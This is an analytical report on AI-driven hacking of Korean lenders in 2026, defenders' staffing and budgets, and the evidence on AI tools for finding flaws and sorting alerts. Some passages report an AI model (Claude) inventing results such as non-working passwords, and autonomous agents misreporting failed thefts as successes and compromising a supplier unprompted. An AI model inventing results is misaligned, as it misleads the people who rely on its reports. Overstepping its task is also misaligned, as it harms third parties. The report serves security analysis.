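At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that AI models can handle grows about sixfold in a year. The leading models of September 2026 could therefore handle tasks about six times as long as the models available when the RAND trial began. The institute's later test, in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network on every completed run, fits this trend. It also makes it less likely that the failures in the Fudan study are permanent limits, because breaking into such a network requires the exploration and planning that GPT-5.5 often got wrong.

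However, none of these figures measure how capable the Korean attacker's own system was. The trend describes the leading models, while ARTEX ran mainly on one of DeepSeek's smaller models. The closest published result is probably DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 20 weaknesses in three tries, but it is only a rough guide because both the model and the agent tool were different.

### Anthropic's two cases

Reports of real attacks avoid the artificial conditions of benchmarks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. As in the Korean case, a single operator used an agent tool against many victims in a short time. The Korean campaign was more public, but it wasn't the first of its kind.

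In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical details others would need to check its account. Still, the admission about invented results makes the report somewhat more believable, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would have had little reason to include it.

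Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in that campaign does not measure uplift. Suppose an operation takes an expert 100 hours by hand, and AI does 90 of them. The expert can then run ten operations in the time one used to take. If the expert has to spend another ten hours checking for invented results, that falls to five. A beginner who can't do the remaining ten hours of work gains nothing, although the AI's share is still 90 per cent. The estimate doesn't show how hard the last tenth is, which is what Kaplan and the president disagree about.

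### The arrests in Seoul

A Korean case from the same autumn comes closer to showing how much AI adds, because it allows a comparison of one suspect's alleged thefts before and after he took up AI. On 26 October, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, private academies and golf courses. Police called these the country's first arrests in a large-scale hacking case involving AI. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, the thefts ran from September 2025 to October 2026, and the alleged ringleader's heavy use of AI from August greatly expanded them.

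Police say the group used AI against 60 of the targets, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Police also mention the tool used in the bank attacks, which HeadTopics identifies as ARTEX. Nothing published connects the suspects to the bank thefts.

유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, dates the ringleader's adoption of AI to late August. In the year before, the group hit about 30 organisations, or 0.6 a week. In the roughly seven weeks from late August to the ringleader's arrest on 15 October, it hit about 60, or between eight and nine a week. The weekly rate therefore rose roughly fifteenfold while police were arresting his accomplices.

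Fifteen is probably too high. Some of the 60 attacks may have come earlier, if he had experimented with AI before he relied on it. Police may also have missed more of the earlier victims, and they are still looking for others. He may have turned to easier targets or improved with practice. But together these effects would have to be very large to account for the whole increase, so AI very likely made him several times as productive.

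The suspect was an experienced hacker. He had taught himself to hack, had done penetration testing for a security company between 2019 and 2022, and had allegedly broken into some 30 organisations before he adopted AI. That makes him a good example of what Kaplan means by multiplied expertise, but not of the president's point about people without special skills. The headline on 유's article, however, describes him as someone who hadn't studied computing and says that anyone can now hack. A police official similarly warned that individuals outside professional hacking groups can now attack on a large scale, according to 조, in *AI로 개인정보 820만 건 유출…3억 6천 요구 일당 검거*.

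The group demanded 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organisations, but only one paid, and it paid just 300,000 won (about $230). The group could now steal data quickly, but it still needed people to frighten victims into paying, and it recruited callers through Telegram to phone the victims' employees. If the Korean banks' attacker was also after money, finding a buyer for the data may have been harder than breaking in.

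Skilled groups use ARTEX too. Microsoft reported on 21 October that a hacking group linked to China had used it against hundreds of organisations, according to Segye Ilbo. In some cases the group went from choosing a target to controlling the target's cloud systems in under three hours. The group had started with access stolen from a supplier, which many beginners wouldn't know how to get.

### The attacks nobody hears about

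Nobody has published a full count of the firms that the Korean attacker tried, so the seven breaches don't show how often the agents succeed. Getting into seven of ten lenders would suggest an extremely powerful tool, while getting into seven of 700 would mean the tool fails 99 per cent of the time. The victims and headlines would be the same in both cases, because cases like these reach the public when the attacks work, at least in part.

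The security company Check Point got a rare look at how AI-run attacks fail. It found 2,557 systems that were running ARTEX or had run it in the past, and ten of them had left their entire databases open, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). In one campaign against cryptocurrency targets, the operator set 292 goals and then gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, nearly 1,400 per goal, and reported 230 findings, but the operator earned nothing. Some agents had mistaken a server's routine success message for a successful theft.

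This is much better evidence of autonomy than anything from the Korean banks, because the records include what the operator typed and what the agents then did by themselves. In other cases the agents did serious damage, including breaking into databases and, once, compromising a supplier without being told to. So agents can now run a long attack with almost no human direction and still fail to notice that they haven't stolen anything. An operator who knew more about cryptocurrency might have spotted the mistake on the first day.

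These ten operators were careless and may not be typical, since better ones presumably lock their databases. Check Point's records also can't be used to measure how much ARTEX helped, because nobody knows what these operators would have achieved without it. Some would have used older tools and broken into fewer systems. Others would never have tried, so even their campaigns that earned nothing added to the amount of hacking.

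## Whether defenders are short of skilled people

Jay Kaplan also argues that defenders are short of talent, a claim that no trial of AI agents can test. Few people in the industry would disagree, partly because the term "talent gap" can mean any of four things.

A bank's portal for loan brokers could remain insecure for several reasons. The bank may have advertised for a tester for a year and found nobody because there are too few of them. It may never have created the job. It may have hired a tester who ran a scanner and didn't understand the results. Or a very good tester may have reported the problem to managers who had other priorities. Kaplan's advice to extend the experts' reach with AI would help most if testers are hard to find, but it would do almost nothing for a bank that already knows about the problem and needs somebody to act on it.

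Each kind of shortage should produce different evidence. If there are too few people, funded vacancies stay open for months and employers raise pay to compete for the same candidates. If there are too few jobs, we should see hiring freezes and qualified people looking for work. If employees lack the skills, fully staffed teams fail tests or misread alerts. If skilled people lack authority or money, investigators later find unspent budgets and warnings that nobody acted on.

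### Staff and money at four banks

The most detailed Korean figures come from data that four of the largest banks gave to Lee Yang-soo, an opposition member of parliament. The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026) reported them on 9 November. Only 17 of KB Kookmin's 1,673 IT employees, or about 1 per cent, were dedicated security specialists. The share was 6 per cent at Shinhan and 5.6 per cent at Woori.

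Seventeen people would be very few for a bank of that size, but the number is hard to reconcile with KB Kookmin's other disclosures. *KB국민·신한·우리銀 보안 외부인력 19%↑…내부인력 증가율의 2배* (이, 2026) gives figures from the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles cyber incidents for the government. They show that KB Kookmin had 63.4 dedicated in-house security staff in 2025 and another 33.3 from contractors. The in-house staff alone would be nearly 4 per cent of its IT workforce. Nobody has publicly explained the difference. The 17 probably reflects a narrower definition of a specialist, and if so, the comparison with Shinhan and Woori is almost useless.

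The share of specialists didn't predict the damage either. Shinhan reported six times KB Kookmin's share but lost data on more than ten times as many people. The table compares the four banks. Hana's staff figure comes from SBS, and the budgets come from Segye Ilbo's *KB국민은행 860억 vs 신한은행 405억… 신한·우리, 보안 예산 줄였다* (2026).

| Bank | Security staff, 2025 | Security budget, 2026 | Share of budget spent | People affected, latest count |
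|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB Kookmin | 63 own, 33 contractors | 86.1 billion won | 60% (expected for the year) | 2,210 |
| Shinhan | 54 own, 44 contractors | 40.6 billion won | 70% in 2025 | 25,796 |
| Hana | 79 in total | 63.6 billion won | 75% of the first-half allocation | 89 |
| Woori | 49 own, 52 contractors | 61.6 billion won | 87% (expected for the year) | no leak found |

KB Kookmin could apparently have afforded more security staff. It expects to leave about 34 billion won ($25 million) of this year's security budget unspent. If a specialist costs 150 million won a year with overheads, which is only a guess, that money would pay for more than 220 specialists, over twice its current security staff, including contractors.

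Unspent money may also mean that the bank couldn't find people to hire, which would support Kaplan. Or the bank may have postponed a software project or asked for more than it needed. No published account breaks down what the money was meant for, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The underspending isn't new. Eight banks, including three that operate only online, spent 74.5 per cent of their security budgets in 2023, 70.8 per cent in 2024 and 69.0 per cent in 2025, according to 전 (2026), in *해킹 여진 속 5대 은행장 '책임론' 부상, 일주일 앞 국감 쟁점*.

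Shinhan's record is more damning. In March 2025, 전 reports, somebody at a board meeting of its parent company urged the group not to neglect investment against new attacks that use AI. According to 임 (2026), in *김정남 신한은행장 내정자 "정보보호 예산 100% 집행⋯AI로 비용 절감*, the bank spent 31.7 billion won of its 45.3 billion won information security budget that year, then cut the budget by a tenth for 2026. A bank that couldn't find people to hire might also cut its budget, but that would be an odd response to the warning at the board meeting. Shinhan looks much more like a bank that knew about the risk and had other priorities.

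Some evidence points the other way. *5대 은행장, 4년 만에 국감 증인 동시 출석…해킹 사고·보안 투자 도마* (이, 2026) reports a member of parliament's complaint that 20 banks had still not fixed 109 of the 4,770 weaknesses that penetration tests had found over five years, which means they had fixed nearly 98 per cent. Managers usually acted on what testers found, although one of the remaining 109 weaknesses could be enough for an intruder. The trouble was more likely in the systems that the banks left out of their regular checks.

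There is little evidence about skills, and the best example is an assessment of Shinhan. When Seoul was choosing a bank to manage the city's money this year, Shinhan scored 7.936 out of 8 for the security and capacity of its computer systems. After the breach, a special check of 680 items in the 14 systems that serve the city found 50 that needed correcting, according to 서울신문's *김인제 서울시의원, 신한은행 정보 유출 사고 질타* (2026). The corrections included better defences against automated, repeated access and a second step at login. The intruder hadn't got into the city's systems, but a bank with 50 things to correct shouldn't score 99 per cent. The assessors probably checked paperwork, or didn't know what to look for.

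### The authority of the security chiefs

A bank's chief information security officer (CISO) sets its security policy and leads the response to an attack. The CISOs of all four banks also hold other posts, and KB Kookmin's has five, including the equivalent job at the New York branch. In three years, only Woori reported a case of its CISO putting a decision on hold or vetoing it over security concerns.

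One such case among four banks in three years suggests that the security chiefs are timid or powerless, though colleagues may have taken them seriously enough to fix most problems before a formal objection was needed. The chiefs' rank makes the first explanation more likely. 박 reports in *해킹에 금융사 CISO 책임 가중됐지만…시스템 주도 권한 부족 우려* that all four are managing directors, while the executives who run the banks' IT are all higher-ranking deputy presidents. The chiefs need the IT department's cooperation to change a system and the finance department's to spend money outside the annual plan. A bank employee told 박 that people may accept a concern more readily when a more senior executive raises it.

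The FSC seems to have recognised the problem before the attacks. In July it advised boards and chief executives to give security chiefs real power over budgets and staff.

Woori is the exception. It expected to spend the largest share of its budget, it had increased its security staff by half in 2025, and it was the bank whose chief had used the veto. It also kept the intruder out, which it credits to its monitoring. Yet it had cut its security budget by 21.7 per cent for 2026, more than any of the other big banks. Woori's experience fits the idea that how a bank uses its money and experts matters more than how much it budgets, but one bank proves very little, and the intruder may have found nothing open there.

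The bank data support a lack of authority more strongly than the other three kinds of shortage. They are weaker evidence of too few posts, because security teams had been growing. According to SBS, teams at 34 financial firms grew by 7 per cent overall in 2025, although eight of those firms, including KB Kookmin and Shinhan, cut theirs. The data don't cover how long vacancies stayed open or how good the staff were, so they can't confirm or refute the shortage Kaplan has in mind.

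### The gap that ISC2 no longer estimates

The security industry has usually relied on ISC2, a nonprofit association that certifies security professionals, for evidence of a shortage. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the worldwide gap at 4.8 million people, with 5.5 million working in the field and 10.2 million needed.

ISC2 calculated the gap by subtracting the number of professionals already at work from the number that survey participants said their organisations required, so it isn't a count of vacancies. If the head of a school with 40 teachers says it needs 60 to teach every child properly but has money for only 42, the school has a gap of 20 by ISC2's method but only two vacancies. In 2024 the gap grew by 19 per cent while the workforce grew by 0.1 per cent, so almost all of the increase came from participants saying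 their organisations required more staff.

ISC2's latest workforce study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), surveyed 16,029 people. It no longer includes an estimate of the workforce gap, because participants in the last two surveys had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. In 2025, 59 per cent reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

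The same survey suggests that a lack of security experts is only part of the problem. Asked what caused their skills shortages, 30 per cent of participants said they couldn't find people with the right skills, and 29 per cent said they didn't have the budget to hire enough people. Hiring freezes affected 39 per cent and security layoffs 24 per cent. An employer that is laying off security staff may still be short of a particular kind of expert, but the labour market probably doesn't explain the size of its team. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) found much the same in Europe, where 56 per cent of the professionals it surveyed called their teams understaffed and 55 per cent underfunded.

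The SANS Institute (2026) likewise concluded from a survey of almost 1,000 people that a lack of skills had become a bigger problem than a lack of staff. But SANS sells security training, and ISC2 is preparing a new certification in AI security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). Both organizations benefit financially from a skills gap. Most people who answer such surveys also work in security, and people in most professions think they need more colleagues or training.

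Job advertisements avoid that bias. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 security postings in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4 per cent from the year before and the lowest in four years of counting. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) points out that the fall is partly a return from an unusually busy 2025, since the total is only about 4 per cent below that of 2024. But postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half.

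These are the experts Kaplan expects AI to make more valuable. He could reply that companies now buy testing from firms like his instead of employing testers, or that they are making a mistake. CyberSN counted job advertisements, not hires, so its figures can't settle the matter. Data on testers' pay would be more useful. But if American employers were desperate for penetration testers, we would expect more advertisements for them. Postings for AI security engineers did more than triple, though only to about 2,400.

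### Murphy and Stone on the trailing edge

If a worldwide lack of people doesn't explain weak defences, neglect might have been a sensible choice, as Murphy and Stone (2025) roughly argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They distinguish leading-edge organisations such as Google, which expect serious attacks and spend accordingly, from trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, staff their security teams poorly and are slow to install updates. They think most companies are closer to the trailing edge. In Britain, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

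Like the KAIST professor Yun In-su, Murphy and Stone think that firms could get away with neglecting security while skilled attackers were scarce, partly because many people with the skills could earn a comfortable living legally. They expect AI to end that protection, leading to many more attacks and making offenders harder for police to recognise by their habits and reused code. A firm that waits until it has been attacked will be competing with hundreds of others for the same specialists, and even after hiring them it could need years to modernise its systems. In their view, the shortage of people is partly a result of the attacks, and a firm can avoid the worst of it by investing early.

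The main example is Equifax, the American credit agency that lost records on about 148 million people in 2017. It had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. An audit years earlier had listed eight deficiencies in how it installed updates, and had recommended an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax didn't carry out the recommendations in time. When a critical update came out, staff installed it within days but missed one old web application, and the attackers got in through that. Two executives had divided responsibility for IT and security between them, their departments communicated badly, and nobody had the power to see the audit's recommendations through.

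The big Korean lenders don't look like they belong at the trailing edge, but neither did Equifax before 2017. *보안에 1200억 쏟은 KB·신한·하나···고객정보는 뚫렸다* (김, 2026) reports that besides large budgets, KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Hana had security certificates, specialist teams and constant monitoring. But their supporting systems were less well protected. According to The Electronic Times' *탈탈 털린 은행권, 계정·접근관리 대수술* (2026), the attackers exploited loosely managed access rights in systems for loan brokers, employees and contractors. Hana has since begun installing a system that limits what each account can do and audits its use.

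A well-funded bank can therefore still have systems on the trailing edge. Murphy and Stone's advice to keep a complete list of every system fits these break-ins better than their emphasis on old software and late updates. Yegaram Savings Bank, which lost data on more people than any other lender in the first wave, may be closer to the kind of firm they describe. But the published figures on staff and budgets cover mainly the big banks, so their theory hasn't been tested on such firms.

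Their forecast of what happens after an attack has been more accurate. Shinhan cut its security budget, suffered a breach and then nearly tripled the budget for 2027. By November the regulators and the banks' IT subsidiaries were recruiting at the same time, and an industry source told the news agency Newspim that people with practical experience were in limited supply and hard to hire quickly. That is the best Korean evidence of a shortage, but it is one person's opinion, without figures on pay or unfilled vacancies to support it.

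Employers also create some of the scarcity. In September, Shinhan advertised for somebody with at least ten years in security and two years leading projects to build AI tools. Few people can have both, because useful AI tools of this kind are only a few years old. Hana asked for three years' experience in security policy for a job that also involved AI security.

The shortage of posts is clearest in the government. Between 2022 and 2025, incident reports to KISA rose from 1,142 to 2,383, while the staff who analyse causes and help prevent a repeat grew from 25 to 37, according to 서울신문's *사이버 해킹 동시다발 터지는데…“KISA 조사 인력, 대형 사고에 중복 투입* (2026). Reports per person rose from 46 to 64. KISA asked for at least ten more posts every year and got fewer than ten. Sixteen of its employees served on more than one of the teams investigating four big breaches. At the Financial Supervisory Service, only 21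 people carry out on-site IT inspections. That would be one inspector for every 28 firms even if they covered only the roughly 580 in the current security review.

### Spending more

Shinhan plans to spend 115 billion won on security in 2027, Hana 100.1 billion and Woori 76.3 billion, while KB Kookmin is considering more than 100 billion. In June, before the attacks, the head of the Financial Security Institute recommended spending 13 to 14 per cent of the IT budget on security, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Post-Network Separation Era Brings Security Paradigm Shift* (2026). The five biggest banks allocated less than that in 2026, from 9.1 per cent of the IT budget at Shinhan to 12.2 per cent at Hana. Shinhan's planned security spending for 2027 would be about a quarter of its 2026 IT budget.

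These increases matter even if some of the money goes unspent. If Shinhan again spends only 70 per cent of its budget, it will still spend about 80 billion won, twice its whole security budget for 2026. Kim Jung-nam, who is due to take over the bank, promised on 4 December to spend all of it, and 임 reports a plan for 330 billion won over three years. Spending everything is a slightly worrying target, because buying another product is an easy way to use up a budget, while finding every forgotten portal mostly takes patience. 문 (2026) reports in *AI 해킹에 놀란 은행권, 내년 보안예산 최대 2.8배 늘린다* that 83.7 billion of Hana's 100.1 billion won is for research, new security technology and preparing for intrusions. The budget announcements don't mention raising any security chief's rank.

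### Holding chief executives responsible

If the main problem is that security chiefs lack authority, it makes sense to put pressure on chief executives, who can overrule a head of IT who outranks the security chief. Parliament's policy committee considered calling the security chiefs to its 19 October hearing but summoned the heads of the five biggest banks instead. On 5 November Lee Eog-won, the FSC's chairman, said the regulator would hold management, including chief executives, "accountable" for serious failures, according to The Korea Times.

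Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University told 박 that a security chief without real authority is merely being told to take the blame. Murphy and Stone reach a similar conclusion from the Equifax breach. They want one senior executive to have the power to approve security changes and, in rare cases, override other business priorities. They would also let consumers sue a company that lost their data after failing to meet a legal standard of reasonable security.

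A tighter privacy law took effect in South Korea on 11 September, less than three weeks before the attacks began. It makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for personal data and raises the maximum fine from 3 to 10 per cent of revenue in the worst cases, according to a summary by the law firm Hwawoo. Those cases include leaks that affect at least ten million people, and wilful or grossly negligent violations repeated within three years. The lenders' breaches affected far fewer than ten million people, and the attacks came soon after the change, so they don't show whether the threat of bigger fines works.

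In December, KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Hana chose new chief executives, while Woori, the only one of the four banks without a leak, kept its own. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Three of the big four banks tap new chiefs* attributes the changes mainly to the groups' interest in capital markets, and mentions the breaches as another possible reason. The pattern is weak evidence that the chiefs were held accountable for the leaks, because if three of the four were leaving anyway, there was a one in four chance that Woori's would be the one to stay. Shinhan's outgoing head will become joint chief executive of the group's securities firm, which is at most a mild punishment.

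### Lim's national platform

Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, thinks all of this is too much for individual firms. He told The Korea Times that a task force led by the president's office should bring together the National Intelligence Service and the science and trade ministries. The task force would build a Korean security platform on a "zero-trust" design, meaning the system keeps checking users after they log in. AI would monitor each user's behavior and continuously adjust their access.

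Lim's case fits the Korean break-ins quite well, because such a platform should stop a loan broker's account that suddenly looks up thousands of customers, and a small online lender could never build one itself. The case is much weaker for KB Kookmin, which has 34 billion won of its security budget unspent and so could do more on its own.

The platform would also need people to build and run it, and banks and regulators are already competing for them. KISA asked for ten extra posts a year and didn't get them. Murphy and Stone's proposal for government-subsidised security audits of small firms is less ambitious and could probably start sooner, but it also depends on people being available to do the audits.

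## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Kaplan thinks AI helps defenders mainly by letting their scarce experts do more. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, is more optimistic. He said in June that everything Amazon had seen showed that defenders were "far more effective" with AI than attackers (Nolan, 2026, *AI is supercharging cyberattacks*).

Schmidt was praising Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. He also can't know about attacks that nobody noticed. But he added that the model performs well only when experienced engineers work with it, and that on its own it raises so many false alarms that developers stop trusting it. He and Kaplan mostly agree on how defenders should use AI, but disagree about whether it gives defenders an advantage over attackers.

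Defenders start with some advantages. A bank has its own source code and can test its systems as often as it likes before an attack. The agents in the Fudan study often failed because they never reached the vulnerable pages, whereas a bank can give its agent a list of every page. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while the bank has to fix its flaws without breaking a service customers are using. Installing updates can mean taking a system offline, which is partly why many companies have installed them only monthly or quarterly.

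Suppose a bank's website has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If AI raises the attacker's chance to 30 per cent per flaw, a break-in is almost certain. If the bank also uses AI and fixes ten of the flaws, the attacker still gets in 97 per cent of the time. If it fixes 18, that falls to 51 per cent. Real flaws aren't independent like this, but the first ten fixes barely lower the risk, and most of the reduction comes from the last few. AI therefore helps defenders much more when they can fix all or nearly all of their flaws.

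### Finding and ranking weaknesses

AI has its best record in finding software flaws. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. With Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model found in an earlier version, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

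Korean firms have had some success too. In a test that began in the summer, the FSC let a first group of firms use AI to examine their own source code. Many found weak login and access checks, as 김 reports in *"AI 공격은 AI로 방어"…금융위, 망분리 규제 전면해제 TF 이달 가동*, and the FSC judged the method quite effective against the kind of flaw behind the recent breaches.

Yet Shinhan and Hana were in that first group, according to The Korea Times' *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), and both lost data. It isn't public which systems they had tested by then. An AI that reads only the code a bank gives it won't find a flaw in a portal the bank forgot to include.

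AI is much worse at judging which flaws matter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares how Claude and the maintainers of open-source software rated the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent, so Claude overrated at least 40 per cent of the flaws by the maintainers' standard. Part of the gap may come from selection, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, and a list chosen for its high ratings will include many that are too high. Garrity suspects that Claude was also working from generic instructions, and that an expert in severity could write better ones. If so, the expert would only have to write the instructions once, rather than assess every flaw.

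Estimates of how often the AI is wrong vary widely. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed for Anthropic. But of 34 reports about cURL, the open-source tool, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The cURL reports came from a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers. People have also searched cURL's code for decades, so it has fewer real flaws left, and a larger share of any new reports will be mistaken. The 94.2 per cent figure makes the AI's findings look more useful than they are, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers never intend to fix.

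### Fixing them

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November, VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

Anthropic counts 629 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck relies on the status shown in the ledger. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement. VulnCheck compares its 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. The number of flaws reported to maintainers would be a fairer comparison, because they can't fix flaws nobody has told them about.

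| | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings, most of them unchecked | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those fixed | 2,298 | 5,083 | +2,785 |
| Fixed, by VulnCheck's count | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's count | 421 | 629 | +208 |

Even on Anthropic's count, the ledger gained about 13 reports for every fix. Some of that gap is a delay, since more than half of the reports entered the ledger in those eight weeks. Some of the reports are also probably wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. But fixing clearly lags behind finding, because both reporting and fixing flaws depend on human work. Anthropic (2026) calls human checking "the rate limiting step" and hasn't yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed.

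KIberblick runs a much smaller search, checking every finding and including proof before a maintainer sees it. It reports that 80 per cent of its 120 findings have been fixed. It has an obvious interest in reporting a high rate, and maintainers can handle 120 reports more easily than 5,000, but the result is what we would expect if Kaplan is right that good human judgement makes machine findings useful.

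The ledger probably makes the problem look worse than it is for a bank. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers dealing with a stranger's reports, whereas Mozilla could fix its 271 flaws because it owned the code and employed the engineers. The Korean lenders lost data through their own supporting systems, which they could repair or switch off. Under the FSC's current review, a firm that confirms a serious flaw must suspend the service immediately. The firm can reopen an essential service with other protections during a long repair, but only if the chief executive approves.

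In May the FSC also promised to go easier on firms whose urgent updates cause minor outages, according to 머니투데이's *"AI 공격은 AI로 방어"…금융사 망분리, '전면 해제'까지 검토* (2026). This is sensible, because a manager who is punished for an outage but not for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet has good reason to delay the update.

### Detecting intrusions and responding

The best controlled study of analysts using AI comes from Microsoft, which was testing its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order without knowing that an AI had arranged them.

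Bono calculated that analysts with the agent could catch up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 per cent of that gain came from skipping the emails the agent had judged harmless. For this estimate, Bono assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain fell to about threefold.

Bono also deliberately made some of the agent's verdicts wrong. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working without AI. Human review of the AI's work is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review emails the agent has cleared, since they will mostly agree with it. That saves time, but if an attacker learns to fool the agent, no person will check the attacker's emails.

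Other studies also found gains. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts with AI finished simulated investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and 22 to 29 per cent more accurately, though the Alliance ran the study with the company whose product it tested. *ContextBuddy* (2025) found that AI guidance raised accuracy on alerts from 65.4 to 86.5 per cent, but a second version that let users switch between all the data and the relevant parts brought no improvement. Its percentages imply that it had only 13 participants. A well-designed tool probably helps analysts, but small design choices can remove the benefit.

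Systems that sort alerts without an analyst are less reliable. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, now an old model, and dismissed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. They often searched the records, found nothing and took that as evidence that nothing was wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. It missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and passed 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people.

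That is a big improvement, but the test was fairly easy. Two types of alert, both triggered by bad requests to a web server, accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Somebody who knew this could have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts with a simple filter and no AI. The agents didn't know it, so the result is still some evidence of their ability, but it is weak evidence of how they would do against an intruder who imitates ordinary customers.

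Responding to an intrusion means working out what happened, cutting off the intruder and restoring the service. *SIR-Bench* (2026) covers only the first part. Its agent recognised 461 of 475 real attacks (97 per cent) and dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms (73 per cent). *SIR-Bench* estimates that human analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms, which would make the agent better at recognising attacks and about equal at dismissing false alarms. But the human figures are general estimates, and no analysts were tested on the same cases.

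*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an AI assistant for its analysts. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time, based on their recollection of how long the work used to take. The assistant could look things up and draft reports but couldn't change anything, so the worst result of a mistake was a wasted investigation. An AI that could shut down a server might stop a thief within seconds, or lock out every customer because of a false alarm. There is much less evidence about how well AI would make those decisions.

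### Sixty thousand signals at Daishin

The breach at Daishin Securities, which nobody has tied to the lone attacker, gives a rough idea of how much time automatic sorting might save. Daishin immediately blocked the addresses attacking its account-opening server, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. But it then spent ten days with the FSI going through 60,000 signals disguised as normal traffic, or only about 6,000 a day.

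If the best system from Tsegai and colleagues did equally well on those signals, it would leave about 11,000 for people to check, which would take less than two days at the same pace. This estimate is optimistic because Daishin's intruder was hiding, unlike the one in the test. Some of the ten days presumably also went on collecting records, which better sorting wouldn't speed up.

A system that misses 3.1 per cent of the attack can still show that a leak happened, because one clear case is enough, but it may not identify everyone whose data the intruder took. If each malicious signal exposed one customer, the system would overlook about 1,200 of the 38,490 victims, and Daishin wouldn't know to warn them.

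There may also have been little to sort. Sixty thousand signals for 38,490 customers is about 1.6 per customer, which would make sense if most of the signals were the intruder's requests. In that case, the slow part would have been finding out what each request had returned. AI could help with that too, but the 18.4 per cent figure would be irrelevant.

Either way, people would still have to judge whether an ordinary-looking request came from a real customer, when the evidence was strong enough to justify alarming thousands of people, and whether the server was safe to reopen. Faster sorting probably wouldn't have saved the data, since Daishin had already blocked the addresses, but it could have put customers on guard against scam calls about a week sooner. An earlier alarm could have done more, and Lee Kwang-hyung recommends that banks immediately question any account, even a legitimate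 one, that retrieves an unusual amount of data in a short time.

### Network separation

Korean banks can't simply connect the best of these tools to their systems because of the network separation rule, which the government introduced in 2013 after an attack paralysed several banks and broadcasters. An FSC official told Seoul Shinmun that an AI can detect attacks only if the bank connects its access records to the system that analyses them, which is difficult because the rule restricts outside communication.

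The argument for easing the rule is that attackers can use any model they like while banks can't. But the closed networks are the only defence that seems to have worked in September, and each connection to an outside AI service is another possible way in. Cybersecurity experts told The Korea Times that removing the protection before a good substitute exists could create new openings.

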